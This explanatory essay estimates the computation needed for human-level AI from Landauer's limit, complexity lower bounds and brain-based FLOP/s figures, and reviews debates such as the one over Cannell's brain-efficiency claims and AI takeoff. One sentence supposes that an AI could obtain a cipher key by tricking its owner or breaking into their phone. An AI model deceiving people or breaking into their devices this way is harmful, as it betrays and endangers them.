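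Both claims are plausible. Riedel gives the example of a rock flying at your head. Trillions of photons reach your eye, and the brain has to reduce them to a choice between dodging left and right, which means discarding nearly all the incoming information. Jared Kaplan, then a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, thought computers in general erase about one bit per operation, because they don't usually do a lot of complicated things with a bit before erasing it (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020*, 2020).

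Carlsmith was more persuaded by how much heat the brain wastes. A typical spike, a neuron's electrical pulse, releases 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ times kT. A molecule of ATP, the brain's main fuel, releases about 25kT, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of them to do the work of one FLOP. Since the brain uses at most about 2 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules per second, it would do the work of fewer than 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. This argument gives a lower figure, but it estimates the brain's computation directly from its fuel use and, as Carlsmith admits, barely uses Landauer's principle.

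The four physicists accepted the limit on erasures, at least as a first estimate, but disagreed about the step from erasures to FLOP/s. Riedel called the step very reasonable, provided a digital computer can simulate the brain's computation without much overhead. Kaplan agreed, but considered the bound so loose that it was almost irrelevant, like using the world's population to cap the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election. He still thought it useful for answering people who say we have no idea how much the brain computes.

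Wolpert accepted the calculation as a back-of-the-envelope bound, but said that no physics journal would publish it and that a rigorous version would take a large research project. The brain keeps receiving new inputs, has parts at different temperatures and contains bits that are correlated over long distances, which complicate Landauer's simple formula. He expected the bound to be far higher than the amount of computation the brain actually does. But he warned that a computer imitating the brain's chemistry could need much more computation than the brain does, because it would have to simulate the interactions between molecules.

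Frank was the most reluctant to give a FLOP/s figure. He suspected that logic gates would be a better unit, and he could not rule out that some slow chemical processes in the brain do useful work for less than kT per operation, which a Landauer-based estimate would not count. He guessed, without much confidence, that their effect would be small.

The bound is therefore probably true, mostly for biological reasons, but like Carlsmith's other figures, it concerns how much computation would be enough, not the minimum needed.

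### Is the brain already near the limit?

These physicists mostly expect the brain to fall far short of Landauer's limit. Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has studied neuroscience and deep learning, disagrees. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), he argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical limit for a machine of its size, and he bases a forecast about AI on this claim.

Cannell first estimates the energy a reliable switch needs. A switch that uses only Landauer's figure of about kT ln 2, or 0.02 electronvolts, is wrong nearly half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts it is wrong one time in a hundred, and Cannell puts highly reliable switching at about 1 electronvolt, some fifty times Landauer's figure. He treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which must use this much energy to pass the bit along. That comes to about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules)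 per bit per millimetre, close to what real chips use. For all the brain's wiring, at about ten bits per second, he gets 0.1 to 1 watt. He also assumes that each synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another) multiplies an incoming signal by a stored weight, with a precision of up to about 8 bits. An analogue device needs about 100,000 charge carriers for that, which adds another 0.1 to 1 watt. Cannell puts the brain's power at about 10 watts, so these estimates leave little room to reduce it.

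If the brain were a million times less efficient than the practical limit, Cannell reasons, computers could keep improving by about six orders of magnitude after matching it. That might normally take two decades, and AI that designed its own hardware might do it much faster. But if the brain is already near the limit, computers will have made most of their possible gains by the time they match it, and later progress will be slower. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell used this argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, who had said the brain's computation was roughly half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. If the brain's hardware and software are both efficient, Cannell wrote, there is "little to no room for recursive self improvement". Days later, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), he softened this, calling a very fast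 takeoff possible but unlikely.

Between these two posts, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel published *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023). He was sympathetic to Cannell's view but felt unable to check it. The contest drew more than a hundred technical comments.

An early reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (DaemonicSigil, 2023), accepts that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier but argues that a machine need not dissipate all that energy when it erases the bit. The machine can in principle recover all but kT ln 2. Physics also doesn't require multiplication to be analogue. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers has to erase at most sixteen bits, which dissipates about 0.3 electronvolts, while Cannell's synapse uses about 6,000. The sixteen-bit figure ignores the intermediate steps, but even the 512 erasures of the 8n²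 rule would dissipate only about 9 electronvolts. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

Cannell answered that every conventional machine, including the brain, dissipates the energy, and that he had meant only conventional machines. He agreed that he should have said so each time.

Cannell's argument about wires held up less well. Steven Byrnes, a physicist, attributed the energy losses in wires to a voltage mismatch. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would be well above the noise in a wire. Chips use the higher voltage for both. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Byrnes (2023) estimated that chips use up to a million times more energy in their wires than they need to, since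 the energy rises with the square of the voltage. Tiny voltage converters or a different kind of switch could in principle close the gap, though Byrnes doubted that chip makers would manage it soon.

This also explains Cannell's best evidence, the match between his tile model and real chips. Byrnes's calculation doesn't use tiles, yet it gives about the same loss for wires at the higher voltage, so the match can't show that the loss is a law of nature.

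A commenter called spxtr gave a counterexample to Cannell's claimed fundamental minimum of 10 femtojoules to send a bit one millimetre along a wire. By spxtr's calculation, a hundred metres of a particular rigid coaxial cable could carry 160 billion bits per second and lose about 0.9 watts as heat, or roughly 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. This is well over a hundred times less than Cannell's minimum. The cable could not fit inside a chip, but a fundamental limit would have to hold outside chips too.

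In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), Gietelink Oldenziel gave $150 each to DaemonicSigil, Byrnes and Ege Erdil, one of the three people behind the CMOS estimate. He judged the entries on whether they brought new technical arguments, not on who was right, but he reported that he had become much more sceptical and that the tile model "seems likely invalid". He still found many of Cannell's points about brain and chip design sensible.

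Cannell thought that GPUs could become ten to a hundred times more efficient before reaching their practical limit. That estimate holds up rather well, since it is not far from the 207-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated without using tiles. Conventional chips probably do have such a limit, but thermodynamics doesn't set it.

A limit on energy per operation doesn't limit the number of operations, as long as somebody can pay for the power. Byrnes thought energy hardly mattered. If an AI as able as a person used a thousand times the power of a brain, he wrote in the prize discussion, its electricity would still cost less than his local minimum wage. At 20 kilowatts and ten cents per kilowatt-hour, it would cost two dollars an hour. Cannell replied that all the energy the world produces would then support only 250 million such AIs. That would still be a huge workforce, especially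 since its members could all share what any of them learned. In the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky*, another critic observed that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory.

Cannell's conclusion is more secure against a scenario in which an AI becomes vastly more capable within days on the chips it already has, because there is no time to build better hardware. But the outcome then depends on how much its software could improve, and the efficiency of a transistor or a synapse doesn't affect that.

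### Energy per operation and energy per task

Yudkowsky's simpler objection to Cannell was that spikes are unlikely to be anywhere near the most efficient way to send a signal. A single spike releases about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules at a synapse and sends thousands of ions through the cell's membrane, and the cell then has to pump them all back.

Cannell answered that, besides passing on a signal, a synapse stores a weight, multiplies by it and adjusts it, and that it needs all those particles to do this precisely. He granted that a synapse would be wasteful by many orders of magnitude if it only combined two single bits. Yudkowsky was not convinced that a synapse needed so many particles. They could not settle this with Landauer's formula, because how efficient the brain looks depends on how much computation a synapse performs, and they disagreed about that.

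Even a correct answer would only give the efficiency of one operation, while a claim about capability is a claim about tasks:

energy per task = energy per operation × operations per task

A commenter called Max H argued this point in reply to the prize announcement. FLOP/s measures what a machine does for its user. A machine with a million FLOP/s can take in a million pairs of numbers each second and return a million correct results. A count of "synaptic operations" doesn't measure this, because nobody can give a brain a list of them to do. One can compare a brain and a chip on a task, but the result depends heavily on the task.

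Multiplication is the extreme case. Max H guessed that a person needs a couple of minutes to multiply two floating-point numbers. A 20-watt brain uses 2,400 joules in two minutes. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit multiplication, more than 10¹⁵ times less. Yet each synapse involved may have worked as efficiently as Cannell believes. The brain wastes energy by using an enormous number of synapses on a job that needs a few thousand transistors. Cannell accepts this for arithmetic, but says his argument concerns tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision.

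For most of the tasks people care about, nobody knows whether the brain's method is close to the best possible or, like long multiplication, far from it. Even if Cannell were right that no machine could perform an operation with less energy than a synapse uses, a program that did the same task in a thousandth of the operations would use a thousandth of the energy. Cannell also argues that the brain's algorithms are efficient, but he calls that argument "softer and less quantitative". The twelve orders of magnitude that Forethought expects from better software would come from reducing the number of operations in this way. To rule out such gains, someone would have to prove that a task needs some minimum number of operations, whatever program performs it.

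## What is proved about how much computation a task needs

A lower bound is a proven minimum on the number of operations a task needs. If a lower bound exceeded the number of operations that physics allows, the task would be impossible, and showing this would require no evidence from brains, present machines or past progress. Every other linking premise relies on at least one of these kinds of evidence.

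An upper bound is an amount of computation known to be enough for a task. Any working program provides one, so the amount used by the best known method is only an upper bound, no matter how long people have failed to improve on it.

### Sorting a billion items

Sorting is one of the few everyday tasks whose upper and lower bounds nearly meet. A billion different items can stand in 10⁹! orders, which is the product of all the whole numbers up to a billion. A program that sorts by comparing two items at a time gets one yes-or-no answer from each comparison, so k comparisons can tell at most 2ᵏ orders apart. The program has to tell all of them apart, because each order needs a different rearrangement. In the worst case it therefore needs

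k ≥ log₂(10⁹!) ≈ 2.85 × 10¹⁰

comparisons, or about 28 per item. Merge sort, a standard method that merges small sorted groups into larger ones, never needs more than 2.89 × 10¹⁰. Nobody will ever improve on that by more than 2%.

The proof covers only programs that learn about the items by comparing them. If the items are whole numbers below four billion, a program can sort them without comparing any two. It puts them into 256 bins according to their last eight binary digits, collects them in order, and repeats this for the other three groups of eight digits, so it handles each number four times. Most lower bounds are similarly limited to a particular kind of machine or program and may not hold for other kinds.

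Landauer's limit sets a lower bound on the energy used by both methods. If the items start in random order and the machine keeps no record of it, sorting turns 10⁹! possible arrangements into one. That removes about 2.85 × 10¹⁰ bits of disorder, which takes at least 8 × 10⁻¹¹ joules at room temperature. This bound doesn't rely on analogy, but it is far too weak to matter. A desktop computer that sorted the items in a minute at 100 watts would use 6,000 joules, about 70 trillion times the minimum. A machine could avoid the minimum by storing the original order, which would fit in 3.6 gigabytes.

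### Counting through every key

In the second edition of *Applied Cryptography* (1996), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier used Landauer's limit to argue that trying every possible 256-bit key will be infeasible until computers are "built from something other than matter and occupy something other than space." A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, and a 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷. Schneier imagined an ideal computer at the temperature of empty space that only counts through these values, using the energy of one bit change per step. He found that the energy of a supernova would not be enough to finish the count.

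The arithmetic is easy to check. At 2.7 kelvin, kT ln 2 is about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules, so the count costs

1.2 × 10⁷⁷ × 2.6 × 10⁻²³ ≈ 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules

The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year and will shine for roughly ten billion years in all. The count would therefore use the lifetime output of about 25 billion Suns. (Schneier used kT without the ln 2 and a slightly higher temperature, which gives 5 × 10⁵⁴ joules.)

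One assumption here is that the hardware erases information as it counts. Counting doesn't have to erase anything, because each number determines the one before it. On the usual view of Landauer's limit, a reversible computer could therefore count using far less energy.

The more important assumption is that an attacker has to try every key. Landauer's limit sets a minimum energy for each step, but the number of steps needed has to be proved mathematically, and nobody has proved that breaking any practical cipher with a short, reusable key takes anywhere near as many steps as trying every key. Key length alone doesn't guarantee it. RSA, an older encryption system, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. A home computer can break a 256-bit RSA key in minutes, because there are much faster ways to find the factors than trying every possibility.

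Even for a cipher with no such weakness, a quantum computer running Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm would need only about 2¹²⁸ steps. At the same energy per step, this would take 9 × 10¹⁵ joules, which a one-gigawatt power station produces in about 100 days. The obstacle would then be time, because Grover's steps have to run mostly one after another, and at a billion steps per second they would take 10²² years.

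Cryptographers have good reasons to trust 256-bit ciphers, chiefly that capable people have spent decades trying to break them. But this is evidence from experience, not a proof. Schneier's calculation shows that nobody will count through all the keys on an ordinary computer, but it does not rule out a faster way to break the cipher.

### Matrix multiplication

Past failures to find a faster method can be poor evidence that none exists, as the history of matrix multiplication shows. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying matrices makes up most of the arithmetic in a language model. The product of two n-by-n matrices has n² entries, and working out each one separately takes n multiplications, for a total of n³.

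For centuries people thought that multiplying two n-by-n matrices required about n³ multiplications. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), the mathematician Volker Strassen reportedly set out in 1969 to prove that two-by-two matrices need eight multiplications, and found a way to do it with seven. The same method works on larger matrices divided into blocks, and applying it repeatedly reduces the growth in the number of multiplications from n³ to n^2.81.

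The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that the number of operations for multiplying two n × n matrices can match or get arbitrarily close to. By 2026, decades of work had lowered the best upper bound on the exponent to about 2.371. The lower bounds had hardly moved. They showed only that the task takes at least a fixed multiple of n² operations, such as 2.5n², so the exponent could still be 2, as many researchers expected.

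In early October 2026, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Rafael Pass soon gave an independent proof, in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026), that shows how to construct the algorithms. On 24 November, OpenAI proved that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4, not 2. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains the idea of the second proof. If a better algorithm existed, one could use it to repeatedly compress a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than another theorem allows. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the computer-checked proof and confirmed it with two separate checking programs, as described in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026).

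The table shows what each exponent would mean for matrices with 10,000 rows and columns if constant factors were 1.

| Exponent | Where it comes from | 10,000 to that power |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Each entry separately | 10¹² |
| 2.81 | Strassen's method | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
| 2.371 | Best upper bound before OpenAI's work | 3 × 10⁹ |
| 2.25 | True value | 10⁹ |
| 2 | What many researchers expected | 10⁸ |

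At this size, treating the best known method as the minimum would have given an estimate about three times too high, and using the experts' expectation would have given one ten times too low. Both errors grow with the size of the matrices.

### What an exponent leaves out

An exponent describes only how the number of operations grows as the matrices get larger. Suppose a method takes 10⁶ × n^2.25 operations. It has the best possible exponent, but it needs fewer operations than the n³ method only when n exceeds 10⁸, when each matrix has more than 10¹⁶ entries. The record-holding methods have this problem. Quanta Magazine (2022) described the record algorithms of the time as "of purely theoretical interest". OpenAI's October proof doesn't construct an algorithm and, according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), provides "no competitive finite matrix size". An exponent also leaves out the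 time a chip spends moving data. Maier concludes that the new result will not change practical computing.

OpenAI's November paper includes a bound for each matrix size. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 10,000 the bound is 5 × 10⁸, while the n³ method uses 10¹², which is 2,000 times as many. A practical method might exist between the two, but the bound doesn't settle whether one does. For two-by-two matrices the bound is only 3, although mathematicians have known since the 1970s that the minimum is 7.

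If each multiplication erases ten bits, the minimum energy for 5 × 10⁸ multiplications under Landauer's limit is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. An Nvidia H100 would use more than a joule to multiply the same two matrices in the ordinary way. As with sorting, the physical minimum is too low to restrict anything an engineer might want to do.

A lower bound on matrix multiplication also does not set a lower bound on the tasks that AI models use it for. A program that answered the same questions with smaller matrices, or with none, could do less work. Maier similarly argues that many graph problems that programmers solve by multiplying matrices may have better algorithms that work without multiplying matrices.

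### How little anyone has proved

The fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, takes about N log N operations for N samples. This had been the benchmark since 1965 and was long expected to be the minimum. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, reports that the minimum in the standard theoretical model is close to N√(log N). For a million samples, that reduces the factor multiplying N from about 20 to about 4.5, though the formula omits constant factors.

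3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any choice of values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three true-or-false variables. Trying every choice for n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 2001, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi put forward the exponential time hypothesis, under which the time needed grows exponentially with n, whatever the method. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) describes how algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. The new algorithms take 2 to the power of n/√(log n) steps, apart from a constant factor in the exponent. Strassle and Subercaseaux extend the saving to any task that a machine could do in a given time if it guessed right at every choice.

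The immediate practical gain is probably small, since √(log n) is only about 4.5 for a million variables. The current algorithms don't threaten 256-bit ciphers, because expressing a cipher as 3-SAT takes far more than 256 variables. But computer scientists had used the hypothesis to derive lower bounds for many other problems, and those bounds are now unsupported.

Few bounds have been proved without such a hypothesis. In 1949 Claude Shannon showed, by counting circuits, that most functions need enormous circuits. A typical function of 100 yes-or-no inputs needs about 10²⁸ logic gates. But it is difficult to show that any particular function is one of the hard ones. Until November 2026, nobody had even proved that some problem whose answers a computer can check quickly needs circuits that grow faster than in proportion to the input.

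OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication led to the first such result. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) shows that no circuit whose size is proportional to the length of a list can detect whether the list contains a repeated item. The required size grows faster than the input by some power of its logarithm, and Go Check Yourself notes that nobody has worked out the value of that power. The result is a major advance in circuit theory, but it also shows how far the theory is from giving a useful minimum amount of computation for writing a novel or designing a drug, tasks that nobody has defined mathematically.

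### A claimed proof that learning human-like intelligence is infeasible

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, nevertheless claim to prove a lower bound for human-like intelligence itself. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build it by machine learning. The argument has five premises:

1. Human thought is a form of computation, so some algorithm produces human behaviour.
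2. Dr. Ingenia works under ideal conditions. She can draw perfect examples from a distribution D, which pairs situations with the ways people might behave in them, and she can use any learning method, present or future. Reality is less kind, so if her problem is infeasible, the real one must be too.
3. She succeeds if she finds a reasonably short program that does slightly better than chance.
4. A problem called Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable. It supplies examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers. Either some short, efficient program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip, and the task is to decide which.
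5. Anyone with a method that solves Dr. Ingenia's problem could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, by running it on the examples and seeing whether the resulting program beats chance.

Therefore, no feasible method solves Dr. Ingenia's problem. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind".

The third premise sets a very low bar, which makes the claim striking. In symbols, the program A must satisfy

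Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B_s is the set of behaviours people might show in it, and B is the set of all behaviours. The fraction is the chance that a random guess falls in B_s. The margin ε(n) can shrink as the length n of the situation's description grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The program needs to meet this standard only with some modest probability.

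The fourth premise rests on a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara, who showed that the problem is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve NP-hard problems that quickly, but this belief, usually written P ≠ NP, is also unproved.

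Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the fifth premise. Dr. Ingenia's method has to work only on examples of human behaviour, but the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, and her method may fail on those. To make the step valid, van Rooij and colleagues require in their appendix a method that works on any distribution. Dr. Ingenia doesn't need such a method, which could learn almost anything.

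Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics would stay the same, so the proof would show that no computer can feasibly learn to label the photographs, even though neural networks have done this since 2012. Van Rooij and colleagues anticipate the objection that AI already works well, and answer that its performance can't scale up to human level. That answer doesn't address Guerzhoy's simpler example. The proof would also imply that a program can't feasibly learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones by their average brightness.

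Under standard assumptions, some patterns are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples. Computer scientists have known this since the 1980s. The output of a good cipher is such a pattern. Human behaviour might be one too, but it has a great deal of structure. A chess player's moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. Learning methods also tend to look for some patterns before others, and these tendencies can suit the data. It is therefore a mistake to infer that human behaviour is infeasible to learn just because some patterns are. Guerzhoy compares this to calling a particular 3-SAT formula hard because 3-SAT is hard in general. The mistake also undermines the claim to a lower bound, since van Rooij and colleagues made Dr. Ingenia's task easier in some respects and much harder in another.

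A repaired proof would need to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that it contains patterns no feasible method can learn. One possible argument is that people sometimes encrypt messages with pen and paper, and no AI could learn to predict the results without the key. Guerzhoy replies that this isn't a natural or interesting learning problem. People can't predict the results without the key either. Whether a machine can feasibly learn human-like behaviour remains unproved either way. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that it can, and his objection doesn't require him to.

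A later paper, Guerzhoy's *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This seems a good reason to doubt that intelligence is intractable in every sense, but it is only an existence proof. It doesn't show that learning from examples of behaviour is feasible, because evolution worked differently.

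### Why worst-case hardness rules out so little

Even a sound proof that a task is NP-hard would fall well short of showing that AI can't do it. Such a proof concerns how the computation needed grows with the size of the problem, so it doesn't establish the size at which the problem becomes too large to solve. It also concerns the worst case, and the hardest examples of a problem may never come up in practice.

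In *Complexity no Bar to AI* (2014), Gwern Branwen responds to the argument that important problems get so much harder as they grow that extra computing power would help an AI very little. He objects that an AI seldom has to solve the exact problem that a complexity theorem is about. It can settle for an approximate answer, avoid the hard cases, or change the task so that the difficulty no longer arises.

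The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of towns, is NP-hard. Yet the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found a route through 1.9 million of the world's towns and other settlements that other researchers have shown to be less than 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. That difference would hardly matter to a delivery company, which could save more by changing the problem, for example by opening a second depot.

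Chess is an even clearer example, because its lower bound doesn't depend on P ≠ NP. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed that, for chess on boards of any size, working out which side can force a win takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the board. Chess programs still became better than every human player, because they play on a board of fixed size and only have to beat opponents who can't work out the perfect move either.

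Branwen also argues that small advantages can matter a lot. If two companies compete for the same customers, the one with slightly better forecasts may win nearly all of them. An AI might therefore gain a lot from an improvement that looks negligible relative to the best possible answer. Complexity theory doesn't address how often this happens, because that is a question about markets and contests.

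Approximation doesn't always help. A key with 255 correct bits out of 256 won't decrypt a message, so if the cipher is sound, no AI can find the key from the encrypted text alone, however intelligent it is. But an AI could also get the key by tricking the owner into revealing it, or by breaking into the phone on which the owner typed it.

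## Estimates taken from the human brain

Nobody has proved how much computation it takes to write a novel or design a drug, but people do both with their brains. The amount of computation the brain does is therefore enough, and most estimates of what human-level AI would need start from it. Brains don't perform floating-point operations, so anyone who wants a figure in FLOP/s has to decide which events in the brain a computer must reproduce and how many operations each takes.

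Carlsmith made the most thorough estimate, after consulting more than 30 experts. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain and that more than 10²¹ is unlikely to be needed. Besides checking against Landauer's limit, he counted the signals between cells, scaled up the computation needed to imitate parts of the brain, and looked briefly at how fast the brain moves information.

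### Counting the signals between cells

Carlsmith relies most on the count of signals, which he calls the mechanistic method. What happens inside a brain cell can affect a person's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that sent the same signals would therefore perform as well as the brain, even if it left out most of the chemistry inside the cells.

In the summary on Open Philanthropy's website, Carlsmith starts from about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. A neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second on average, and each spike travels to the synapses that connect it to other neurons. Multiplying the two ranges gives

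(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second

In a simple model, a spike that reaches a synapse adds a number to a running total in the next neuron, which takes about one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP in case synapses do something more complicated, so this part of the model needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The model also has to compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, or again between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. The top of the range is roughly enough to run a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron, a set of equations for the electric currents through the cell's membrane. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, estimates that such a model needs about 1,200 FLOP per neuron per simulated millisecond. A simpler model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich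 needs 13. If Izhikevich's model is good enough, this part of the total falls from about 10¹⁷ to about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith guesses that learning and the brain's less familiar signals, such as chemicals that spread slowly through the tissue, would not add much to the total. He accepts that some of these processes may matter a lot to what a brain can do, but most are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes, so a computer would need fewer operations to track them.

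Some ways of modelling the brain give much higher figures. Beniaguev and colleagues used a deep neural network to predict the behaviour of a single neuron, and a network like theirs for every neuron would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s, a million times more than Carlsmith's central figure. The difference comes from how closely the model has to follow each cell. Neuroscientists can't yet settle that, because they can't measure what a neuron does with its inputs in a behaving animal well enough.

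The method could also give too high a figure. Applied to a computer chip, with one FLOP counted for each transistor switch, it would give thousands of FLOP for a single 8-bit multiplication. Neurons may likewise be small parts of larger operations. Carlsmith finds the arguments for figures below his range more convincing than those for figures above it.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, revises the estimate downwards for this reason. He thinks 10¹⁴ synapses and a firing rate near 0.1 per second are better guesses, and he allows one FLOP per spike through a synapse. He would then reduce the estimate by another factor of about 100, because a programmer who understood the brain's learning method could write it directly for a chip instead of simulating the neurons that carry it out. He admits that he does not justify the 100. His final figure, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s,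 is meant to be a very conservative upper bound, and is about what one 2023 gaming graphics card can do. He gives a 75% chance that such a card would be enough to run an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann.

### Scaling up from a part of the brain

Carlsmith's functional method starts with a part of the brain whose task a computer can already do, then scales up the computing power needed for that task to the whole brain. The classic choice is the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do this with 10⁹ calculations per second. More recent neural networks that predict the signals leaving the retina suggest 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

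The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's figure therefore gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain, and the neural networks give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Most of the disagreement is about what the retina does. Moravec left out a good deal, including how the retina anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light. The neural networks capture more of this but probably also do a lot of unnecessary arithmetic, because nobody designed them to minimize it.

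A second version uses the visual cortex, the region that processes what the eyes send. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 takes about 10⁹ FLOP to label a picture. People can recognise around ten pictures per second, so matching their pace takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith then needs two more numbers, one for how much more computation the classifier would need to be fully as good as a person, and one for the share of the brain that does this kind of work:

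10¹⁰ FLOP/s × 100 / (0.01% to 0.1% of the brain) = 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

With other values that Carlsmith considers possible, the result ranges from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. He calls his estimates of the two numbers "very made-up". The result roughly matches that of the mechanistic method, and he takes this agreement as weak evidence that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ isn't far too low.

### Traversed edges per second

The communication method compares brains and computers by how fast they move data, which can also limit a computer's performance. The research group AI Impacts used traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of connections a supercomputer follows each second as it searches a large random network. If a spike through a synapse counts as following one connection, the brain manages 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. Eight leading supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS, and at that ratio the brain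 would correspond to 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Paul Christiano made a similar comparison with a single V100 GPU and thought that the brain moved information no faster than the chip did. The V100 performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so this suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less for the brain. The two results differ by a factor of at least a hundred, although both start from the brain's communication. Converting communication to FLOP/s requires assuming that the brain has the same ratio between them as some machine, and engineers chose that machine's ratio to suit their customers' programs. Carlsmith did not vet either estimate. TEPS may be more useful without the conversion, as a separate requirement for a machine to meet.

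### Newer figures

Many writers still take their number from Carlsmith. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts his estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, with a factor of ten either way, and notes that the question of how much computation a brain does "has no canonical answer". It treats the brain as a convenient unit and does not claim that 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would reproduce a human mind.

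*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that the hardest tasks to automate need about as much computation as the brain. It converts Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to 3 × 10²² FLOP a year, raises this to 10²⁴ because the brain "is known to be highly efficient", and calls the result the minimum computation needed to run the AI. But Carlsmith's figure is not a minimum, and it is already an estimate of what a computer would need, so the brain's efficiency is not in itself a reason to raise it. A modeller could reasonably raise it by assuming that real AI software will be wasteful. *GATE* does allow for an error of a factor of 100 in either direction.

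*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) considers a more demanding goal, brain emulation, which has to reproduce the processes inside a brain as well as the behaviour they lead to. In 2008, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail. The 2025 report still calls hardware requirements "radically uncertain", because nobody knows which details an emulation can leave out.

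They do show how much the required computation depends on the way a programmer writes the simulation. A typical simulation updates every neuron and synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times per second. An event-driven one updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, which at Carlsmith's firing rates happens once every one to ten seconds. In their estimates, this reduces the computation for a whole brain by several orders of magnitude, even if the simulation still updates every neuron at each time step. A high estimate may therefore include computation for updating synapses that no spike has reached.

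For brains the size of a mouse's or larger, they consider memory and the connections between chips a worse obstacle than arithmetic. El Capitan, one of the fastest supercomputers today, has about 42,400 times the processing power of a leading supercomputer from 2004 but only 540 times the memory.

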